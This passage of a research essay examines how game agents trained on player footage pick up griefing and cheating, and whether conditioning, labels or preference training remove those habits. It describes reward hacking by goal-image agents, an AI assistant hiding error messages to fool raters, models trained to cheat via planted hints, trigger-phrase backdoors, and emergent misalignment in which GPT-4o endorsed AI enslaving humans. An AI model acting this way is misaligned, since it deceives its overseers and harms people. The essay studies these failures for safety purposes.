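The robotics company Physical Intelligence uses a refined version that labels each action instead of each attempt. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. A second model, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until the task is done. If an action improves on that estimate by enough, the training data labels it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". When the robot is put to work, it is always given the "positive" label as input. Combined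 with practice and human corrections, the method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

Labelling each action would help with some misconduct in games. A label for a whole match marks everything in a won match as winning play, including a player shooting a teammate for fun. A good value function would mark that shot as negative because it lowers the team's chance of winning.

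But the same value function would also assign a high value to digging through a neighbour's wall if that were the quickest way to the mine. Amin and colleagues reward only success and speed. To test whether the method could remove one bad habit, folding a T-shirt with the collar face down, they counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up. A developer who wants the neighbour's wall left standing would similarly have to include that in the definition of success.

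### Which players a win selects

Bayes' rule gives the effect of asking for a result. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, use it to write the ideal outcome-conditioned agent as an ordinary clone with adjusted probabilities:

π(a | h, R) = π(a | h) · P(R | h, a) / P(R | h)

If taking an action makes the result twice as likely, the agent takes that action twice as often as players did. The rule applies to kinds of player as well. For a kind k, such as saboteurs,

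odds of k given R = odds of k × P(R | k) / P(R | not k)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often this kind of player gets the result with how often everyone else does. Asking for the result makes the agent play like this kind of player more often if the ratio is above 1, and less often if it is below 1.

Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 recordings of a team game. Saboteurs made 300 of them and won 20% of their matches, while everyone else won 50%. The saboteurs have 60 wins and the others 4,850, so saboteurs make up 3% of the recordings but only 1.2% of the wins. The table repeats the calculation for cheaters. All the figures are invented.

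| Players | Share of recordings | Result requested | How often they get it | How often others get it | Share among those results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs | 3% | A win | 20% | 50% | 1.2% |
| Cheaters | 2% | A win | 90% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Cheaters | 2% | A top score | 20% | 0.6% | 40% |

Asking for a win removes more than half of the sabotage but makes cheating nearly twice as common. Asking for a top score increases cheating much more, because very few players reach one without cheating. A studio that wants an opponent able to challenge experts has good reason to ask for a top score, but the resulting agent would play like a cheater two times in five, to the extent that a clone can copy cheating from recordings.

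Some misconduct has no effect on the result, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and asking for a win leaves it as common as before. Crouching repeatedly over a beaten opponent, for example, barely changes a player's chance of winning. In Minecraft, a developer might ask for sessions in which the player made a diamond pickaxe, but a player who burned down a barn on the way to the mine may have been just as likely to make one.

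The ratio also changes during a match. Suppose that when a team is far ahead, it wins 98% of the time with a saboteur and 99% without one. If saboteurs are again 3% of the players in that position, they are still about 3% of the winners, so asking for a win does little to stop the agent from shooting its teammates once the match is safe. Now suppose that when a team is far behind, honest players come back to win 0.5% of the time and cheaters 20%. If cheaters are 2% of the players in that position, they account for 45% of the comebacks.

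Developers can also make the request stronger. Amin and colleagues describe a setting, β, that in effect raises the likelihood ratio to a power and is 1 by default. At β = 5, asking for a win would cut the saboteurs' share to 0.03% and raise the cheaters' share to 28%. The team mostly avoided high values because these can push the robot into extreme movements.

Retraining can have the same effect even if no one changes that setting. If a developer asks for wins, trains a new agent only on the games the old one played, and asks for wins again, each round multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.8. After five rounds, cheating's share would again be 28%, assuming it still wins 90% of the time. Amin and colleagues add the robot's own attempts to the earlier data instead of replacing it, which would slow the increase.

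In one respect, asking for good outcomes is safer than reinforcement learning. An ideal outcome-conditioned agent never takes an action that nobody took in the recordings, because the formula multiplies the action's probability in the recordings, which is zero. So it shouldn't discover exploits by trial and error the way the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* did. A developer who adds the agent's own games to the data loses some of this protection, because a game the agent wins through an accidental exploit becomes another winning recording.

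### When luck decides the result

Asking for a good result can also fail to produce one. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with three choices. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles, and one of them gives 1 about half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average reward is −2.5. The recordings contain each choice equally often.

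If the developer asks for a result of 1, the agent copies the players who got 1. Two-thirds of them took the safe choice, and one-third gambled and got lucky. Copying that mixture gives the agent an average of −0.17, although the safe choice would give it 1 every time. More data doesn't help, because the unlucky gambles are labelled with a different result, so they aren't among the examples the agent copies when asked for 1.

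Paster and colleagues found the same weakness in larger games. In Connect Four against an opponent that played partly at random, an agent conditioned on results scored 0.80, where 1 is the best possible average. In the number puzzle *2048*, where new tiles appear at random, it scored 0.57. Researchers had mostly used Atari games and simulated robots, and the near absence of chance in these had hidden the problem.

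An agent asked to win can still learn common misconduct that rarely leads to a win, because some players who commit it win by luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an abstract example that can be pictured as a race. At the last corner, 99% of drivers lunge down the inside and hit the car in front, and 1% of them win. The other 1% of drivers wait for a gap, and 99% of them win. Lunging and waiting therefore account for equal numbers of wins, so an agent asked for a win lunges half the time. It wins only half its races, when always waiting would have won 99% of them.

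They prove that asking for results does produce the best play when actions have predictable effects and the recordings contain enough examples of the right result to ask for. The guarantee weakens as the requested result becomes rarer. If α is the share of recordings that reach it, ε is the chance at each step that the game does something unpredictable, and H is the number of steps, the agent may fall short of the request by up to

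ε(1/α + 2)H²

In the cheating example, about half the recordings are wins and about 1% are top scores. The possible shortfall is about 26 times as large for a top score as for a win, so asking for a top score, which selects the most cheaters, is also the least reliable request.

Information that the players had but the agent lacks has the same effect as luck. In the earlier two-door corridor example, the cheaters know where the opponent is and usually win. An agent asked for a win will therefore copy their confident aim more often than a plain clone would, but it will still pick the wrong door half the time.

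Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER. It groups recordings by how the player acted, while ensuring that a recording's group doesn't help predict chance events. It then labels every recording with its group's average result, so a lucky gamble gets the same label as an unlucky one. Their agent chose the safe option every time in the gambling example and scored 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in *2048*.

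The remedy would increase the risk of selecting cheaters. If the groups matched the kinds of player in the table, the cheaters' recordings would all be labelled 90% and the honest players' 50%. A request for 50% would exclude every saboteur, but a request for 90% would select only cheaters. Real groups would be less tidy, since some honest experts also win most of their matches. Still, a method that is better at separating skill from luck is also better at picking out cheats that work.

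None of these experiments included players who griefed or cheated. The effect on misconduct is a prediction from Bayes' rule, and nobody has measured how closely a trained game agent would match it.

### Labels for conduct

A developer can ask for something other than winning. Suppose 10% of drivers in a racing game ram others. They win 60% of their races and everyone else wins 50%, so asking for a win raises the rammers' share to about 12%. Suppose also that 10% of the rammers' races are free of collision penalties, compared with 80% of other drivers' races, whether or not the driver wins. Asking for a win without penalties then cuts the rammers' share to 1.6%. The improvement depends on the game penalizing the driver at fault, which *Forza Motorsport* did not always do.

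The next step is to label the conduct directly. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this with text in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained small language models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic classifier scored every sentence for toxicity, and the team put a marker meaning good or bad in front of it. When they used the trained model, they started it with the good marker.

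The average toxicity score of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. Deleting the worst documents also worked well. But in two other tests, on private personal details and code style, deletion reduced the models' general ability more than any other method did. Marking the bad text lets a model still learn from it, which matters if, as Longpre and colleagues found, models trained on toxic text are better at recognising it.

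Marking each sentence worked much better than marking whole documents, which suggests labelling gameplay a few seconds at a time instead of a whole match at once. Using the markers from the start of training also helped. In the test on personal details, where lower scores are better, a model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, and one trained with them only in the second half scored 0.0018.

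The good marker gave only partial protection. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to provoke bad output, keeping and varying the ones that worked. After ten rounds, the model with markers was still up to ten times better than the plain one on toxicity, but its toxicity score was rising and showed no sign of levelling off. By analogy, an agent asked for good conduct might still start griefing on a server where everyone around it does.

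Later systems have adopted similar labels. Korbak and colleagues mention that Google's PaLM 2, a much larger language model, got good results on toxicity with markers on only a fraction of its training text. Physical Intelligence has extended the idea to robots. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on data that included failed attempts. People rated each attempt from 1 to 5 and marked the stretches that contained a mistake. When the robot is used, it receives a request for high quality and no mistakes. With these labels and other detailed descriptions, it could learn from data of mixed quality without getting worse at its tasks. The mistakes were things like failing to grasp an object, so the study did not test whether this method removes malicious behavior.

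Labels leave the bad behaviour in the agent, where someone can ask for it. The earlier TNT example had 50 recordings of griefers lighting the fuse beside a stranger's house and 99 of ordinary players leaving it alone. Suppose a detector marks 45 of the griefers' recordings as bad and every other recording as good:

| Request | How often the agent lights the fuse |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Good conduct | 4.8% |
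| Bad conduct | 100% |

Asking for good conduct works exactly as well as deleting the 45 recordings would. The drawback, shown in the last row, is that the agent trained on labelled footage griefs every time it is asked to, whereas the one trained on unlabelled footage griefed about a third of the time in this situation. This might be useful to a studio that wants a reliable griefer to test its reporting tools.

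The danger of this approach depends on who controls the label. A company that runs the agent on its own computers can fix the request at "good" and prevent users from changing it. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, as Magne and colleagues did with NitroGen, users can request whatever they like. Filtering out griefers' recordings before training is safer in that case because the agent never learns from them.

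Labels can also depend on information the agent won't have, which brings back the problem of luck. In the earlier example, there are 100 moments beside a house whose owner the screen doesn't show. In 90 of them the house is the player's own, and 30 of those players light the fuse. Suppose this time that 5 of the 10 players beside a neighbour's house light it too, and a reviewer who knows who owns each house marks those 5 moments as bad. Players light the fuse in 30 of the 95 moments marked good, so an agent asked for good conduct will blow up a neighbour's house 32% of the time, compared with 35% for a plain clone.

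Reviewers labelled recordings of a player blowing up a house "good" when the player owned the house. Prompting the trained agent with "good" doesn't change who owns the house in front of it. Even with accurate labels, the agent can learn to spare a neighbour's house only if it has some way to recognise one.

### Asking with a picture

The result an agent pursues can be a reward, such as a score, or a goal, such as reaching a particular place. *RvS* (2021) uses a single formula for both. Pantograph's Minecraft agent Pan pursues a goal, which the user supplies as a picture.

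To train Pan, Pantograph took a frame from later in a video and treated it as the goal of everything before it, a method called hindsight relabelling. If a player tries to build a tower and ends up in a ditch, the video still shows how to reach a ditch. From such examples, the model learned a value function, which here estimates roughly how likely the goal frame is to appear later. It also learned which frames tend to come next when a player is heading for a given goal. Neither step requires a record of which keys the player pressed, so only the last stage of Pan's training needed recordings with actions.

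Hindsight relabelling treats each recording as a successful attempt at whatever outcome it shows. A video that ends with a stranger's barn in flames therefore trains the model to produce that image. Anyone can then request the same outcome with a screenshot, even if no one labelled the footage as griefing. Alex, the Pantograph founder, wrote that people can give the model new goals much as they prompt a language model, and that the company was considering a public service that would let people put Pan on their own servers.

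For ordinary requests, giving the agent a goal should make pointless griefing less common. One of the goals in Pantograph is to harvest and replant a field. Players who burn down barns rarely end up looking at a freshly replanted field, so the likelihood ratio for arson is well below 1.

Asking for a good outcome makes misconduct more common when the misconduct helps to reach that outcome, as cheating did when the request was a win. Another of Pantograph's goals is a longer cobblestone wall, and a player can dig up the stone or take it from a neighbour's wall. If 5% of players take the neighbour's stone, and this makes them twice as likely to finish, they supply 9.5% of the recordings that reach the goal picture. An agent that only imitates those recordings would take the neighbour's stone about that often. An agent that picks whatever action its value function rates highest could take it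 nearly every time, because that is the surer way to finish.

An agent whose goal is a picture can also make its screen match the picture without doing the intended task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure in a way its designer did not intend. Pantograph gives reward hacking a separate heading in the report on Pan. An agent asked to fill a gap in a village wall could, for example, walk to a part of the wall that has no gap. This does no harm, but an agent could also match a picture of open ground by removing a house that is in the way.

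A goal picture constrains only what it shows. If it shows the neighbour's wall intact, the agent can't reach the goal by taking stones from the visible part of the wall, but it could still take them from the back. Giving the agent a series of pictures leaves it fewer ways to do this. In the robot that Ai and colleagues describe, a second model supplies these pictures by drawing the scene as it should look a short time later. In a game, though, a model that had learned from griefers' videos might itself draw the hole in the neighbour's wall.

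No picture can show that the owner agreed to a demolition, because the empty plot looks the same either way. A user could put that kind of condition into words, but Pan did not yet understand language when Alex described it. Alex said that larger versions would.

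## Whether preference training after imitation removes the problem

Preference training corrects the agent after imitation, whereas filtering and labelling change what it learns from. People compare examples of the agent's play, a reward model learns which ones they prefer, and the agent practises to earn a higher score from that model. Chatbot developers use the same method.

Jelley and colleagues, who likened players' malicious behaviour to a language model's toxic text, ran the closest test on a game agent. Preference training after imitation worked, but it taught the agent to prefer one of three harmless routes, and a script supplied the preferences.

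### Three routes across an island

The experiment used one map of the team game *Bleeding Edge*. Each player starts at one of four points on a small island and runs to one of three jumppads, which launch players onto the main island. An efficient run takes about 10 seconds. Players choose a jumppad partly according to where their opponents are, so none of the routes is wrong.

The game's servers had recorded the players' controller inputs, so the team didn't have to infer them from video. The unfiltered data contained 71,940 individual recordings from 8,788 matches, or 9,875 hours of play. The team trained a model with 103 million parameters to predict the players' inputs from the screen. This base agent reached a jumppad in 56% of 1,000 attempts, most often the middle one, which players also favoured.

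The team then trained the agent to imitate 300 chosen recordings, 100 for each jumppad, all successful and all with the character used in the tests. Its success rate rose to 89%. An agent trained only on those 300 recordings succeeded about 80% of the time.

The broad training also left the agent with a habit that the 300 recordings didn't contain. When the agent missed a jumppad and hit the wall behind it, it could turn round and try again, while the agent without broad training kept running into the wall. The team noticed this by watching the agents and didn't measure it. This habit was useful, but a harmful one could survive training on good examples in the same way.

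### How comparisons become a reward

Next, the team recorded 2,400 attempts by the fine-tuned agent and used 1,000 of them to train the reward model. The script ranked attempts that reached the chosen jumppad above those that reached another, and ranked both above failures. Within each group, it ranked faster attempts higher.

A reward model gives each recording τ a score r(τ). The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to get scores from comparisons, assumes that a rater prefers recording A to recording B with probability

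σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Training makes the following loss as small as possible, summed over all the pairs, where τ_w is the preferred recording and τ_l the other:

−Σ log σ(r(τ_w) − r(τ_l))

If the two recordings have equal scores, the model gives the rater's choice a probability of 50%, and the pair adds 0.69 to the loss. If the rater's choice scores 2 points higher, its probability is 88% and the pair adds 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore corrects the scores most strongly when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order.

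Preference training uses only the difference between two recordings' scores, so a comparison can't establish that the behavior in either is unacceptable. If both recordings show the agent burning down a stranger's house, the rater still has to prefer one.

The reward model reused the fine-tuned agent's processing of the screen and reached over 90% accuracy on new pairs after about 100 comparisons. Fifteen recordings make 105 pairs, and Jelley and colleagues estimated that a person could label 100 in under an hour.

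A simpler reward model, which received random summaries of the screen, shows how this step can fail. Its accuracy for the right-hand jumppad fell to about 20% as the number of comparisons grew. The team suspects that it had learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful right-hand runs began. A reward model for griefing could similarly learn to penalise TNT instead of the destruction of other people's houses.

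In the last stage, the agent played 9,600 more episodes, which took about a day. The reward model scored each episode as a whole, and training made the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely. The training changed only the last part of the network.

### Why the right-hand jumppad was harder

The agent learned to reach the left jumppad consistently. When the team rewarded it for reaching the right jumppad instead, it succeeded only about 40% of the time after the same amount of training.

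The fine-tuned agent's behavior was the cause. Half of all episodes began at the starting points on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right began there. In those episodes the agent almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded, so training had hardly anything to reinforce.

Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a stage before the online practice. They used the reward model to pick the best 20% of the 1,000 training recordings and trained the agent to imitate them, which made right-hand runs more common. With the same day of practice, the agent then learned to go right almost every time. Correcting the base agent directly, without first training it on the 300 chosen recordings, also gave more even results because the base agent still took more varied routes. But it learned more slowly and succeeded less often in the end.

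This kind of correction therefore depends on the agent still behaving well at least occasionally. In the earlier TNT example, the clone lights the fuse beside a stranger's house 34% of the time and leaves the house alone otherwise, so there is plenty of good conduct to reinforce. But an agent with a long memory that has settled into a griefer's role may blow up every house for the rest of the session, in which case practice starting from that point would produce no better behavior to reward.

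Language models can have the same problem. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained two models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint to a wrong answer, then tried to train the cheating away. The smaller model followed the hint on 72% of the questions it could otherwise answer. After reinforcement learning alone, the rate was 75%, because the model made too few honest attempts for training to reward. When the model first imitated some honest answers, reinforcement learning cut the rate to 1.3%, but the model also became less accurate on ordinary questions.

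### Preferences from real people

In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team used people's judgements on a much larger scale. A person gave their cloned agent instructions in a simulated playhouse, such as putting a tissue roll in the bathtub. Raters watched recordings from the agent's viewpoint and marked when it made progress or a mistake. They made 5.1 million marks over 364,690 episodes.

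Two free-form sessions are hard to compare, so the reward model learned from comparisons within a single session, scoring the moment after a positive mark higher than the moment before it. After this training, the agent's success rate was more than 90% of the human rate in the same role.

The raters marked progress on a task, so an agent told to fetch stone could have earned a good mark for taking it from a neighbour's wall. But the method would suit training against griefing, because a rater could mark down the second at which the agent lights an explosive without marking down the hour of farming before it.

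The DeepMind team kept training the agent to imitate people while it also learned from the reward. If that human play included griefing, the imitation training would keep teaching the agent to grief while the reward discouraged it, so this part of the procedure would need to change.

Preference training has also improved Minecraft agents. In *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024) trained two existing agents on about 100 recordings per task, sorted into good and bad by people or by the game's task scores. Performance across 17 tasks rose by an average of 72% for one agent and 82% for the other. Imitating only the good recordings was less reliable. In one task it cut the score from 42.0 to 18.2, while training on both good and bad recordings raised it to 57.2.

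However, Zhao and colleagues adjusted only the goal, a list of numbers that directs the agent's network, and left the network itself unchanged. Any griefing habit in the network would remain, and a different goal might bring it out. None of these projects tried to correct misconduct.

### Griefing that raters never see

The script in *Bleeding Edge* had plenty of examples of every route. Griefing may be much rarer. If an agent griefs in one episode in 1,000, the chance of at least one such episode among n random ones is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance,

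n = log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Raters would have to watch about 3,000 episodes, as many as in the earlier example of checking footage. At five minutes each, that would take 250 hours and cost $5,000 at the $20 an hour OpenAI paid its Minecraft contractors. The raters would see only about three cases on average, and they would need to watch around 100,000 episodes to collect 100.

If one recording in 1,000 contained griefing, a random sample of 1,000 recordings, the number used to train the *Bleeding Edge* reward model, would have a 37% chance of containing none. If the sample contained one case, that recording would appear in only 0.2% of the possible pairs. A reward model could therefore be over 99% accurate on these pairs without being able to detect griefing.

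If the raters never saw an act, what the agent learns about it depends on how the reward model scores unfamiliar behaviour. *FDPP* (2025), a study of preference training for robots, found that the reward stayed near zero for positions outside the sampled recordings. A reward near zero is not a penalty, so it wouldn't discourage an agent from going through somebody's house to reach something the raters liked.

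Testers can do better than wait for griefing to occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that the risk differs from one prompt to another. If prompt i produces the unwanted behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

A few high-risk prompts often account for much of this total. In a game, the 1-in-1,000 rate might come from a TNT scene that arises in 1% of episodes and ends in an explosion 10% of the time. Testers who place the agent in that scene need only 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing an explosion. They could also read the probability of lighting the fuse from the model's output, without waiting for the agent to act.

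Jones and colleagues measured such probabilities on small sets of prompts and used the highest to predict the worst case in much larger sets. When they went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. A studio could use this approach to estimate what its agent might do in untested situations, provided they resemble the tested ones.

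Testers still have to think of the right scenes. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, note that automated and human playtesters can expose different behaviours and defects, which is a reason to use both. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) reports that training a language model to show one behaviour sometimes brought out a second, unrequested one. When the researchers trained the model against the second behaviour first, it appeared 0% of the time, but they had to know about it in advance.

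### What the rater can't see

A rater who watches a house explode may not know whose house it was. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) proved that when raters see only part of the situation, training can, under certain conditions, favour whatever looks best to them, even when something else is better. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If a person who sees no error assumes the installation worked, the assistant learns to hide errors.

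Suppose a rater values clearing a building plot at 1 point, leaving it alone at 0 and destroying a neighbour's house at −10. The rater believes there is a 95% chance that the house belongs to the agent. The expected value of the demolition is then

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

Given what the recording shows, the rater reasonably prefers the demolition. But the same preference rewards the agent for demolishing a neighbour's house. If raters watch from the agent's viewpoint, training might also reward the agent for facing away while the house burns.

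The studio could tell raters who owns each building, or ask the victims to rate the episode themselves. The rater in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) also had more than video. It was an AI model that compared racing agents using footage and data on how they drove, and a Bradley–Terry model turned its choices into a ranking. An AI rater could also watch thousands of episodes cheaply.

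If raters are given more information, the reward model needs it too. Otherwise it would have to give identical recordings the same score, whoever owned the house, and the agent would learn to demolish both houses or spare both. As with conduct labels, the agent also needs a way to tell whose house it is.

### Removed or only suppressed

An agent that has stopped griefing may have lost the habit or may only have become less likely to show it. The difference matters if someone trains the agent further, or if it plays so many games that even a tiny chance of griefing would lead to some incidents.

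Many versions of preference training penalise the model for departing from its original behaviour, as in the earlier formula for an agent held close to human play. Under that formula, a low score makes an act rarer but never impossible. If the reward model scores lighting the fuse one point below walking away, and λ = 0.2, the clone's 34% chance of lighting it falls to about 0.35%. In a million such scenes, the agent would still blow up about 3,500 houses. Jelley and colleagues didn't need this penalty, and *FDPP* found that reducing it brought the robot's behaviour closer to the raters' preferences.

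Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained the language model GPT-2 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. On prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the network's weights barely changed. The parts that promote toxic words were still there but less active, and the researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating them.

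*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) examined four models and found that a few toxic neurons don't fully explain the drop in toxicity. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) also treat incomplete removal as a problem, and report that light further training can easily undo DPO and similar methods. Their alternative, which trains the model until its internal representations of toxic and harmless text are hard to tell apart, resisted such reversals better.

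In their cheating experiment, He and colleagues tested how long a correction lasts. The table shows how often their larger model followed the hint on questions it could otherwise answer. Their own method, PEARL, adds practice attempts that begin partway through a cheating answer, so the model learns to recover.

| Correction | Straight afterwards | After unrelated training | After training on 2,000 cheating examples |
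|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating honest answers | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The model had followed the hint 70% of the time before correction, so most of the improvement remained after the unrelated training. The rewards were for correct answers, not for matching anyone's preferences.

Researchers disagree about how general this relapse is. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) summarises a theory by Ji and colleagues that corrected models tend to return towards what they learned first, because that training involved far more data. However, *Alignment Pretraining* found no such return after harmless further training. A study by He and colleagues also found none, though the model they corrected gave harmful answers on many subjects rather than cheating on cue.

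Game agents may forget more easily. Baker and colleagues' Minecraft agent lost useful skills during reinforcement learning unless they penalised changes to its behaviour, and a griefing habit might disappear in the same way. But a user who downloads a corrected agent may train it on new footage that contains griefing. That case is closer to the last column of the table.

PEARL suggests a useful exercise for a game agent, in which some practice episodes begin with TNT already against a neighbour's wall and a lighter in the agent's hand, and the agent is rewarded for walking away. This would also supply scenes that random play rarely produces. Other episodes should put the agent beside its own house and reward it for blowing the house up, so that it doesn't just learn to avoid explosives.

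The Minecraft experiment proposed earlier could show whether preference training removes the habit of griefing. Researchers would use it to correct the agents trained on 10% griefing footage, then have both these agents and the ones trained on clean footage imitate the same few minutes of new griefing. Both groups already know how to demolish a house, so if the corrected agents take up griefing much faster, preference training had only suppressed the habit.

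## Whether misconduct learned in games carries over to other settings

A griefing agent on a Minecraft server can destroy a player's virtual house. But some of the companies that train on gameplay want to control real machines, and a delivery robot that had learned to ram whatever was in its way could break someone's leg.

Aggression within the rules of a shooter is harmless in the game, but a robot that did anything similar to a stranger in a corridor would cause serious harm. Ordinary combat footage, which must be far more common than footage of griefing, therefore matters here too.

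### From game clips to robots

Pantograph, which made the Minecraft agent Pan, wants to build robots that can work unaided for hours. Recordings of robots are scarce, so it hopes to train its models on internet video, and it uses games as a testing ground. Pan can act only in Minecraft, so it doesn't demonstrate the move from games to robots. In July 2026, Pantograph planned to train larger models on a wider range of visual environments in the following months.

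General Intuition trains its model on Medal's clips. In June 2026, chief executive Pim de Witte told GamesBeat, in *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, that the team had moved the model into real robots much faster than it expected. The company had also signed its first outside partners in games, simulation and robotics.

General Intuition's main demonstration uses a large four-legged robot. i-SCOOP's *General Intuition bets billions that video games can teach AI to act* describes the robot exploring the company's office with a single camera while the same model played a game like *Fortnite* on a nearby monitor. The team had adapted the model to the robot using eight minutes of real-world data collected on the street. The robot occasionally clipped a chair leg or a bin. Silicon Canals adds that people walked through the office during the demonstration,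 and calls the result suggestive but not conclusive. Neither account gives a collision rate or describes how the robot behaved when someone blocked its path.

Eight minutes of data at 20 actions a second contains only 9,600 actions. If nobody stepped in front of the robot during those minutes, the model could rely only on what it had learned from gameplay when somebody did so in the office. New footage can't be expected to correct a habit in situations it doesn't show. A little new footage did replace most of the routes that Pearce and Zhu's *Counter-Strike* agent had learned, but both the old and new footage showed the same map.

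The notes to Latent Space's podcast interview with de Witte, *World Models & General Intuition*, describe transfer in steps, from arcade-style games to realistic games and then to real-world video. They also mention agents that hide and peek round corners as players do. This behaviour makes sense in a shooter but would be odd in an office, and none of the accounts of the robot mentions anything similar.

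According to i-SCOOP, de Witte ruled out using General Intuition's models for agents that harm humans or for lethal autonomous weapons, partly because he thinks such weapons would lead other countries to escalate. He welcomed their use in search and rescue. The company has also tested the model on drones, and de Witte said it works on anything a person can control with a game controller or a keyboard and mouse.

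These limits on customers matter more now that the company is starting to make its models available, as Takahashi reported in September, but they don't change what a model has learned from the clips. A heavy robot can hurt someone by barging past them, even if it has no weapon and nobody ordered it to attack.

General Intuition is probably aware of the problem. Riley (2026), in *Game-clip AI startup General Intuition in talks to raise $300M*, lists Adam Jelley among its founders. Jelley was the lead author of the *Bleeding Edge* study, which warned that agents would copy players' malicious behaviour.

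### Habit or disregard

An agent that has learned from footage to attack people who get in its way may have learned only a habit of attacking when the screen looks like a shooter and a figure appears. Or it may have learned a general disregard for others, so that it gives no weight to harming people in any setting. Both agents would behave the same way in the game, because every scene there is a game scene.

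When two rules earn the same reward in training, an agent can learn the wrong one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the platform game *CoinRun*. During training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go to the end of the level, which during training had worked as well as looking for the coin.

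In a hypothetical case, each of the two agents controls a four-legged robot in a dim warehouse. The control software draws a crosshair in the middle of the camera image and a battery gauge in the corner, where a shooter game would show the player's health. A worker steps out from behind some crates.

The agent with the context-bound habit is dangerous to the extent that this picture resembles a shooter. If someone turns on the lights and removes the crosshair and gauge, this agent should treat the worker like any other obstacle. The agent with a general disregard for others will push past the worker either way. It will do the same in a hospital corridor that looks nothing like a game, and it may also harm people in ways no game taught it, such as parking across a fire exit.

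Misconduct that an agent shows only in game-like settings could still appear outside games, because many real machines give their operators a view much like a game's. For example, people steer drones with a controller while watching a camera feed with symbols drawn over it. The similarity that lets a company reuse a game model on a robot could also bring out misconduct the model learned in games.

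The harm also depends on what the controls do. A model trained on shooters learns to pull the controller's right trigger when an enemy is in the middle of the screen. On a walking robot, the trigger may do nothing. But if an engineer has assigned it to the nozzle of a cleaning robot, pulling it when a worker is in the middle of the camera's view sprays detergent in the worker's face.

### What happens in language models

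The closest evidence comes from language models. Researchers train a model on one narrow kind of bad conduct, then ask it about unrelated subjects. If the bad conduct spreads to those subjects, they call this emergent misalignment.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect and described it in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security hole but did not mention it. They then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers it called for AI to enslave humans, and in others it gave dangerous advice. The table shows roughly how often it gave such answers to eight selected questions.

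| Version of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 0% |
| Trained on insecure code | 20% |
| Trained on the same code, which users had requested for a security class | close to 0% |
| Trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase, then questioned without it | under 0.1% |

The rate was about 6% on a larger set of questions. In the expanded version the team published in *Nature* in January 2026, the newer GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time.

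The 20% rate supports the idea of a general disregard, since none of the training examples concerned slavery or world government. But other results from the same project look more like habits tied to particular contexts. The model trained with a trigger phrase gave misaligned answers to many kinds of questions, but almost only when the phrase was present. Models trained to continue lists of numbers with ones that have ugly associations, such as 666, gave misaligned answers only to questions laid out much like the training examples. A model can therefore learn a broad disposition that appears only in certain contexts, and a test without the right cue will not detect it.

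Later experiments produced the effect with many kinds of training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft agent.

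*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) describes the same group's later attempt to train a model to give bad advice only about medicine. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't work. They succeeded only by penalizing the model for changing its behavior on those subjects. Bad behavior across subjects fitted the training data with a smaller change to the model than bad medical advice alone, which may be why training tends to produce it first. If game agents are similar, developers can't assume that bad habits will stay within games unless they train the agents to keep them there.

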